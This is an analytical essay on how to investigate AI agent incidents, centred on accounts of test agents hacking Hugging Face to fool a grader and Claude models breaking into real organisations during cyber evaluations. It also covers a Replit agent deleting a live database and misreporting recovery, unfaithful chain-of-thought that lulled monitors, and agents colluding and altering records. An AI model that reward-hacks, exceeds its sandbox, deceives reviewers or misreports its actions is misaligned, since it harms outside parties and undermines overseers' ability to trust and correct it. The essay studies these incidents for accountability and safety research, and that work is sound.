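An earlier OpenAI review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes in more detail how people reached a decision. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

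Before the release, the model had done well in automated tests, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery. The people in charge therefore had to choose between good test and trial results and the testers' vague feeling, and they went with the results. In its post, OpenAI called this the wrong call and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

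This account is close to a second story because it covers the cues, the options and the reason for the choice, so a reader can see why a sensible person might have released the update. It also led to a fitting remedy, since the company said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good.

OpenAI did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose that 1 update in 20 is bad, and that testers express doubts about that one and about 9 of the 19 good ones. Their doubts would then raise the chance that an update is bad only from 5 to 10 per cent. The decision might still have been poor, because a short delay would have done little harm, but the bad result doesn't prove that it was.

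### Hindsight as a company's defence

In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI concedes, with the benefit of hindsight, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The sentence mentions no people, and OpenAI does not specify which signals it means or what the response would have been. Journalists made the statement sound more like a confession. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, made the company the subject. By September, the Reuters report on the May activity described OpenAI as saying that the signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which turns a remark about what was possible into an admission of fault.

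Researchers developed the argument about hindsight largely to protect nurses, pilots and operators from unfair blame. A large company with lawyers could use the same argument to excuse almost anything, since every failure looks clearer afterwards.

The best answer to this objection is to separate what staff would have had to predict from what they already knew. Hindsight bias is a good reason to doubt that anyone in May should have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face, but not to doubt that a team saw forbidden internet access that month or that responders found the message board in June. The rule against internet access also existed before anyone broke it, so a reviewer can check whether staff enforced it without considering what happened later, much as a hospital can count missed hand-washing without asking which patients fell ill.

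Warnings written before an incident are also free of hindsight. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman's September 2026 *New York Times* investigation, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the incident with concerns that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. In the version printed in the Indian newspaper DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A spokesman said that OpenAI took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

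If the report is accurate, it identifies the competing goal missing from OpenAI's own account and greatly weakens hindsight bias as a defence for the executives. The warning also specifically concerned poor monitoring during tests, which was a large part of what went wrong. But the reporters looked for warnings after the attack. Executives at a company like OpenAI may receive many, and nobody has published the ones that came to nothing. To judge the reply fairly, an investigator would need to see the other warnings from those months and what executives did about them.

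In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), published the same day, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called for replacing the management and for holding the board liable if it did nothing. This moves the blame from the sharp end to the blunt end. The executives deserve the same questions as the on-call staff about what they knew and what they were trying to do, but they have less room for excuses because they can change the tools, staffing and authority that someone on call on a Saturday has to work with.

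Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures in the following weeks, in which their models had hacked real systems during tests. Under the substitution test, this suggests that OpenAI's staff were not unusually careless, but it could equally mean that the whole industry's precautions were too weak.

An experiment could settle part of the argument. OpenAI could mix the records of 27 June with alerts from hacking tests that ended without incident, and give them all to experienced responders at other companies who did not know which incident the records came from. The responders would then say which runs they would stop. If most of them let the 27 June run continue, the defence would be much stronger. However, the publicity would now make it hard to find responders who did not recognise the case.

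### Who may investigate

So far OpenAI has mostly investigated itself. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had outside advisers and oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee. The security firm CrowdStrike took part, but as one of the experts hired to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers.

OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That window suits a study of the attack, but it excludes the observations in May, the advice on 27 June, the repairs in early July and the response on 19 July. The decision to resume testing is the only major staff decision within it.

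State prosecutors have shown more interest in what the company did. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Attorneys general can compel answers, but they are trying to find out whether anyone broke the law, which gives employees a reason to say as little as possible.

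Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are new and narrow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and there is no sign that the Hugging Face attack did. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether a hacking test meets those conditions.

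Even when the California law applies, the developer has to report only the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. These details would not reveal what staff knew or why they decided as they did. The law also protects certain safety employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger, which could help people like the two who wrote the emails. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for a report, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

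The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models without undue delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames. This is probably because the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, and OpenAI kept this one for internal research. The rules might more easily cover the smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale. The gap is awkward because a company may run its least tested models only internally.

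Even when companies must report incidents to a government, someone still has to investigate the causes. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued since 2016 for independent oversight of algorithms, including reviews of failures similar to the NTSB's investigations of transport accidents. The NTSB can compel testimony, and American law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. A board that investigates AI incidents would need similar powers and legal protections, along with staff who can read an agent's records.

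The United States tried something similar for computer security in 2022, when the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board with members from public agencies and private companies. In 2024 the board concluded that a break-in at Microsoft had been preventable and criticised the company's security culture, so it was willing to look at the blunt end. But it could not compel anyone to cooperate, some members worked for competitors of the companies it reviewed, and the government dismissed all the board's members in January 2025.

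An independent board could ask the on-call staff questions that OpenAI's report doesn't answer, such as what they thought the 27 June alert meant, how many similar alerts they had seen that month, and whether they believed they could stop the run. Because a subpoena is outstanding, their lawyers would probably advise them not to answer unless the law barred their answers from being used in court.

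## When the actor is an AI agent

Local rationality is a principle about people, so an investigator who applies it to the agents that attacked Hugging Face has to work out what knowledge, attention, goals and resources mean for an AI model, and whether it is still safe to start by assuming good faith.

### Which parts carry over

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts human-factors methods to incidents involving AI agents. It covers causes in the system, such as its training, causes in the context, such as the task and the tools, and "cognitive errors", in which the agent fails to observe, understand, decide or act properly. The paper applies these error labels only to flaws that show in an agent's output or behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a mind like a person's. The same caution applies to saying that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something.

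An agent's knowledge comes from its training and its context, which is the text available to it at a given step. The context includes the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and whatever its tools have returned.

A false belief explains a good deal of the Hugging Face attack. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data from a program by exploiting a specific flaw. According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to get the data without using the flaw. They could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for taking a shortcut. OpenAI was not using such a grader, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool one, and they seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

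An agent may also not know the rules. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives its Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent models looked outside, went outside or tried to in 21 to 32 per cent of cases. When the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, described the sandbox and its rules, the figure fell to about 2 per cent or less. An investigator should therefore read an agent's instructions before concluding that the model is reckless. But ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack. The agents' instructions limited them to the intended flaw, and METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

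Attention is in one way easier to study in an agent than in a person. The Royal Majesty's investigators could not tell whether the officers had seen the letters on the GPS display. An agent's transcript, the record of its instructions, actions and tool outputs, can show whether a warning was in its context, but not whether the warning affected what the model did next, because a model can act as if a line in its context were not there. During a long run, early instructions may also have dropped out of the context or survived only in a summary, so the investigator needs to know what the model received at each step. Sometimes the surrounding software is at fault, as in Ezell and colleagues' example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because it never receives all the error messages.

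An agent's goals come partly from its task and partly from tendencies it learned in training. About 30 to 40 per cent of the hacking test's programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, by its creators' estimate. The agents kept looking for other ways to score, where a person with an impossible assignment might have reported the problem and stopped. OpenAI called the main model a "highly-persistent internal model". The agents may also have treated requests from other agents on the message board as instructions. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with each other in some cases.

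Investigators of human accidents usually look for a shortage of resources, because people cut corners when they are short of time, but in the Hugging Face case, plentiful resources were part of the problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some had large enough budgets to run for many days. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and more of its budget left.

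### Why good faith cannot be assumed

The assumption that people at work rarely intend harm rests on long experience of people. Pilots want to get home alive, nurses dread hurting a patient, and both can lose their jobs. Nobody has comparable experience of AI models, whose tendencies come from training, in which a developer repeatedly adjusts a model to do more of whatever scored well. If cheating scores as well as an honest solution, training can strengthen a habit of cheating without anyone intending it.

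METR and Redwood found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the grader worked and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so assuming malice isn't justified either. The agents were rational in Newell's sense, in that they chose actions they expected to serve their goals, but so was the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed his plane. It matters more that hundreds of agents treated breaking into another company's computers as an acceptable way to pass a test.

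A second story about an AI agent has to include how training produced the tendency behind its action, so an investigation that ends at "the agent wanted to pass the test" stops too early. An investigator who learns that a pilot wanted to land on time can usually take that wish for granted, because it is ordinary and the airline did not create it. But a developer shaped the model's tendencies, even if unintentionally, and can change them. Every copy of the model also shares those tendencies.

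The next questions are which training tasks rewarded this kind of behaviour and whether anyone checked how the agents had earned their scores. One lead is that, according to OpenAI's report, its agents began leaving each other notes in May during training tasks they could not complete. If agents that found a way round whatever blocked them then scored better, training would have encouraged later agents to look for workarounds. Testing this hypothesis would require OpenAI's training records.

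Comparing versions of a model can also help. ETV Bharat reports that Claude Mythos 5 "went rogue" 25.8 per cent of the time in the Siren test, compared with 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and Claude 5.5. "Going rogue" is apparently a narrower measure than looking outside the sandbox. The newer models had received extra training against breaking rules, which one of the test's developers said could be a main reason for the improvement.

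However, the newer models may simply be better at recognising a test. In another case, during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being evaluated. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could still do the same thing to a real developer.

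### The record an agent leaves

An AI agent's transcript can give investigators evidence that they usually lack in human accidents. It can contain every instruction the agent received, every command it ran and every result that came back, often with the chain of thought it wrote before acting. Because the model wrote that reasoning before the outcome, hindsight cannot have affected it, as it can affect the account of a witness interviewed a week after a crash.

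Investigators can also often run the system again. A model can start the same task many times with no memory of earlier attempts, whereas the Royal Majesty's second officer could not return to the bridge without knowing about the grounding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations. An investigator can compare those nine runs with the other 34 instead of relying, as the substitution test does, on colleagues' guesses about what they would have done. Researchers can also resample a run by restarting it from a chosen point, with or without edits.

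Such an investigation depends on someone keeping the records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete inputs and outputs, including the reasoning, along with the exact model version, its settings and the state of its tools. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. An investigator who hears about an incident two months later may find that the inputs and outputs have been deleted or were never stored.

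### Whether the written reasoning is true

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the model. To test this, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

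*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 models that anyone can download acknowledge hints that change their answers, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29 per cent. Acknowledgement rates in these cases ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across model families. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5 per cent. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did, so an investigator can't assume that a larger model gives a more honest account.

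The figures are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

What an investigator can find also depends on which text they have. Many models write a long passage of thinking and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, an acknowledgement of the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent it appeared in neither. An investigator with only the answers would find no acknowledgement of the hint in about two thirds of the cases, compared with about one in eight for an investigator who also had the thinking.

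Models also write misleading reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked at answers in which a model had skipped over a plainly illogical step without admitting it. In a separate session, the researchers asked each model to check its own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases. The researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of such errors, but this seems too strong because the same model also flagged 40 of its 56 other answers. Even a perfect score would only show that the model can find the error when asked to look. Similarly, the anaesthetist could explain the effects of high blood sugar after the incident but had not necessarily thought of them in the operating room.

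*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint tests themselves, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at answer C, find a good argument for it and write that argument down. The argument would be part of how the model reached its answer, even though it omits the professor's opinion. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but the omitted hint may be what an investigator most needs to know about, because removing it could prevent a repeat.

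How much an investigator can conclude when a chain of thought doesn't mention an influence depends on these rates. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a misleading note in the context influenced an agent, and the chain of thought doesn't mention the note. If the model acknowledges such influences 89.9 per cent of the time, and never cites one that had no effect, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. If it acknowledges them 39.7 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 38 per cent.

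What an agent writes down is usually better evidence than what it leaves out. If it writes a plan to get round a restriction and then follows each step, the plan probably influenced its actions. An agent's notes may also be more revealing on long tasks than on multiple-choice questions, because it needs them to keep track of the work. The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote openly about cheating. But developers can make this evidence less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for thinking about cheating led them to hide those thoughts.

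### The Replit agent that "panicked"

An agent's later explanation of its actions is weaker evidence than the reasoning it wrote at the time. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent later called this a "catastrophic failure on my part". According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also said, "when pushed", that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission.

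A language model answers a question about its past actions by processing the conversation so far and writing a likely continuation. When the conversation contains a deleted database and an angry customer, the model is likely to write that it "panicked" because people in that position often do, and the result sounds like a person remembering a bad moment. The model may have been able to draw on a record of the commands it had run, and on its earlier reasoning if that was still in the context. Even so, nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation matches what caused the deletion.

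The agent's statements were also unreliable on a matter that other people could check. SFist (2025) reports Lemkin's complaint that the agent fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that would undo database changes, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups. If investigators can't rely on what the agent said about whether recovery was possible, they have even less reason to rely on its account of a feeling, which other people can't check.

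People invent reasons for their actions too, as the shoppers with the stockings did. But a human witness experienced the event and may have some memory of it that a careful interviewer can recover. An interviewer who restores the context for a model is only giving it more text. The model's answers can still suggest hypotheses, which the interviewer should check against the transcript, for example by looking at what the database returned just before the deletion.

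The confession is also a typical first story, in which the agent admits fault and the explanation stops at its bad judgement. Masad's comment suggests a better explanation. In a post quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he said that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". If an agent can reach live data while it is building and testing, the freeze works only if the agent follows the instruction. Separating the development and production databases would protect the live data whatever the agent did.

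### METR and Redwood's inquiry

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published the most thorough outside study of an agent incident so far. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and they spoke with nine researchers. They estimate that they captured a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had altered some of the records, but the changes the investigators found were small and obvious.

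The three investigators could not read all this in six days because many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely on much of the analysis unverified.

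The investigators' most important finding for anyone who investigates this way is that the AI analysts would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst given the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

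The second analyst correctly found something that made the action understandable from the agent's position, but took local rationality too far by treating it as a reason to think the action less serious. Fellow participants can't authorise a break-in, even if their approval explains it. A human investigator can make the same mistake, but here it could affect hundreds of summaries at once, so the investigators feared that their report was too charitable to the agents.

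The choice of analyst made this worse, because GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found no case of it deliberately misleading them, but could not rule this out. Even a fresh copy that does not know the outcome may still share the tendencies that caused the trouble. Using a model from another company would reduce that risk. Investigators could also mix in transcripts in which people had already confirmed misconduct, and count how often the analysts described it plainly. An analyst with sound judgement can still miss material it is never given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-run search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in.

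The investigators also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers had no access either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it removed one of the main advantages of investigating a machine, which is being able to rerun it. At least one agent decided that another was doing something malicious and stayed out of the attack. Researchers could have put copies of the model in the same position to find out how often they refused, and whether a clearer instruction would make more of them refuse.

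Critics complained that the team was too small and its remit too narrow. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The remit excluded the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Some critics added that an inquiry is hardly independent if the company can remove passages from the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

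The complaint about independence has some merit. The investigators acknowledge that wanting companies to keep cooperating influenced their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They also say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, it invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, and gave them much more data.

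The limits on scope did more damage because they excluded training, which a second story about a model needs to cover. At OpenAI's request, the seven agreed questions included whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could therefore report that the test contained impossible tasks, but they could not find out why the models responded by attacking another company.

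## A worked case: Claude in evaluations wrongly connected to the internet

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found break-ins in its own hacking tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, said that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its main explanation for the break-ins, largely because of methods that investigators can use on a model but not on a pilot or a nurse.

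### The July explanation

Staff had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look. They could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Anthropic was using.

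In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the last, an unreleased research model could not reach its assigned target, looked for alternatives and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

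Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test), because the models had been misinformed and believed that the systems they reached were simulated. It made an exception for Opus 4.7, which had recognised a real system and carried on, and it said that Mythos 5's conduct fell short whatever the model believed. It cited "blameless postmortem culture" to explain why it was treating the fixes as its own responsibility rather than partly Irregular's, and it judged the models with similar leniency.

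Anthropic had based its claims about what the models believed on what they wrote in their chain of thought. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on this evidence alone. Its researchers now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

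### Reading the reasoning again

Mythos 5 called its surroundings a simulation for most of the run. Early on, it wrote that one obstacle "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step, it wrote that uploading to the real registry would be a real attack and not okay, and then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. It never systematically tested whether that was true.

On a closer reading, the researchers found five places where the model responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work whether or not the system was real. This could mean that the question didn't matter much to the model, although in none of the five was it considering a harmful action.

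The experiments with planted hints showed that models don't write down everything that influences them. A written justification can also persuade whoever reads it. When the researchers ran one of the company's automated monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, but about 50 per cent once they removed the model's reasoning. The July investigators seem to have made the same mistake, taking the model's description of its situation as evidence of why it acted as it did.

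### Interrupting the model with questions

The researchers also cut transcripts off at chosen points, inserted a question from a human, and collected many answers. The copy of Claude that answers has not reached the outcome, unlike a witness interviewed after an accident.

Shortly after Mythos 5 decided on the upload, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88 per cent of its answers. About 180 actions later the figure was around 15 per cent, and it was near zero when the model published the software. Late in the run, the harness replaced the earlier text with a summary, and the figure rose to about 40 per cent. The model's own accumulated text had therefore probably lowered the figure. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question promised that its answer would stay private (27 per cent, compared with 13 per cent).

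The wording of the questions affected the answers, as it does with human witnesses. Asked whether it had authorisation to attack the real company, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers then asked who exactly had granted it, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it couldn't point to a grant, it answered every time that it had no permission. That question suggests its own answer, as "Didn't you notice the high-level alarm?" does. The response shows that Opus 4.7 can apply the rule once someone spells it out, but it is weak evidence about what the model was doing during the attack.

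When Opus 4.7 was asked, in a more neutral way, to divide its confidence among three descriptions of the target, it gave an average chance of 25 per cent that this was a real company with no connection to the exercise. If that estimate played any part in its behaviour, the model accepted a one-in-four risk of attacking an outsider.

### Changing the evidence and running it again

The researchers also resampled the runs, often after editing what the model had just seen. They restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the upload and added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent.

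This is the best evidence against the July explanation. If a false belief had been driving the attacks, weakening it should have reduced them. A nurse who has picked up the wrong drug may explain away one warning after another, but confusing the drugs doesn't explain why a nurse would say that this might be the wrong one and inject it anyway.

The belief still had some influence. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It stopped only when it was nearly certain, although a serious doubt would have been enough to stop a careful person.

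Another edit added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. This drop resembles fixation in people.

In July Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. But when the researchers resampled from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic had credited the model for what may have been luck, which is outcome bias in the model's favour. The model might still have stopped later if it had continued. If every block of ten actions gave it the same 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if one decision to continue makes the next more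 likely, it might never stop. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is the case.

These reruns are imperfect copies of the original events. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems. Each rerun also began with the model's earlier misconduct in its context, so the model may have continued partly because it was following the pattern in the text. Edited and unedited reruns share these faults, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single rate.

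### Showing each cue to a fresh copy

Arguments about hindsight usually depend on how clear a cue was to someone who did not yet know what it meant. Investigators can rarely measure this in people, but they can measure it in a model. The researchers showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 run on its own to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system.

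The copies knew neither the story so far nor how it ended. If many of them see the same output, the way they split measures how ambiguous it is. Near-unanimous answers mean a clear cue, and an even split means an ambiguous one. The published figures are averages over all the outputs, so they give the general picture and not a score for each cue:

| How the output was read | Mythos 5 | Research model |
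|---|---:|---:|
| Real, according to fresh copies | 79% | 66% |
| Real, according to the reasoning during the run | 1% | 31% |
| Simulated, according to the reasoning during the run | 72% | 38% |

The figures for the research model cover only the period when it was testing whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence from that period did point to a simulation, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. The defence that the cues were ambiguous is much weaker for Mythos 5, because most of them looked real individually and the model could tell.

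Even so, the gap between 79 and 1 per cent overstates the bias. The copies were asked whether the system was real, while the original model was working on a task, and in 27 per cent of cases its reasoning did not address the question. The assessment also gives no rate for outputs from systems that really were simulated. If fresh copies called 70 per cent of those real too, the 79 per cent figure would be little evidence that they could tell real systems from simulated ones. The chemical plant example likewise lacked a count of false alarms.

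Removing the context also removes information that the model was entitled to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. A copy that starts with even odds should then be 80 per cent sure that the system is real. A model that starts out 99 per cent sure of a simulation, because its instructions said it was offline, should put the chance that the system is real at only about 4 per cent. After four independent outputs of the same strength, it should reach about 72 per cent. But the actual outputs were not fully independent, because a convincing replica of the internet would have produced all of them.

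Fresh copies can therefore show how ambiguous each cue was, but not whether the overall conclusion was reasonable. To judge that, it would help to give them the original prompt and a random selection of outputs, including some from real simulations, and see when their conclusions change.

### Looking inside the model

The last method examines activations, the large sets of numbers a model produces as it processes text, rather than what the model said. Researchers use tools to try to translate activations into words. One tool produces a short description of what an activation seems to represent. Another measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

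Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The second tool found signs of words like "probably" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text.

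Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. The first tool can produce made-up details. Its description of some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing" may also be just a summary, because an answer arguing that the situation is a simulation is a justification for continuing. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being misleading, so the September assessment doesn't say that it lied.

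### Three models, three explanations

The July report explained most of what happened by one false belief. The later experiments separate the models:

| Model | What its reasoning said about the target | Effect of evidence that it was real | What stopped the model in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | More doubt in its reasoning, no clear change in its actions | A flat statement that the host was real |
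| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | None | A note forbidding access |
| Research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It occasionally stopped | A statement, placed in its own reasoning, that the target was real |

Statements about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour far more than evidence that the target was an established business. The model engaged the real company's system in about 69 per cent of unedited reruns, and in 67 per cent when the researchers added a record showing an established business. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model read from the system without changing anything. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A prompt that stated the limits of the exercise might well have prevented this incident. But questions about who owned the target, or whether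 the model had permission, appeared in the model's reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

The research model's trouble began when its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, leaving it with an impossible task and no way to give up. The researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty. After that, it always ended the task within four turns of finding the target gone.

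The fourth incident, from January 2026, supports the same conclusion. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target offline and tried to abort, but the command failed because someone had misconfigured the harness. During the run, the model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a stranger's machine.

### Weighing the two readings

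The September reading fits Mythos 5 better, but the operational failure is still part of the explanation. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The prompt also gave the models a false premise from a source they had good reason to trust, much as the infusion device indicated to the anaesthetists that nothing was flowing. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an interim post from 31 August, outside testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, but the description would then be false and would mislead the model about what it has found. The testers must also confirm that each task can be solved.

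Other tests suggest that better set-ups would help a lot, though less with Mythos 5. In Siren, a test with deliberately weak sandboxes, the newest models almost stopped leaving when told the rules, but Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of cases, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. In the British government's tests, where Mythos 5 pressed a developer to approve malicious code, Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain the model's behaviour. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that telling the model a real person was involved did not lower the rate of attacks.

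Investigators can also apply the substitution test almost literally by putting other models in the same position. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, while seven other Claude models did so in 12 to 39 per cent. This looks more like the case of the van driver who kept reversing into things than that of the anaesthetists with the faulty device. However, the surroundings in this version really were simulated, so a model that said so was right.

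The September researchers knew the outcome too. They write that Mythos 5 "should have clearly understood" that its actions were out of scope, which is first-story language. They also learned what had mattered before choosing which moments to rerun and which cues to strengthen. The experiments offer some protection against hindsight bias, because the fresh copies and reruns had no information about how the original runs ended. But the researchers studied these runs because they ended badly. In most hacking tests, a model that treats its surroundings as simulated is correct, and nobody has published how often the same reasoning appeared in runs where it did no harm.

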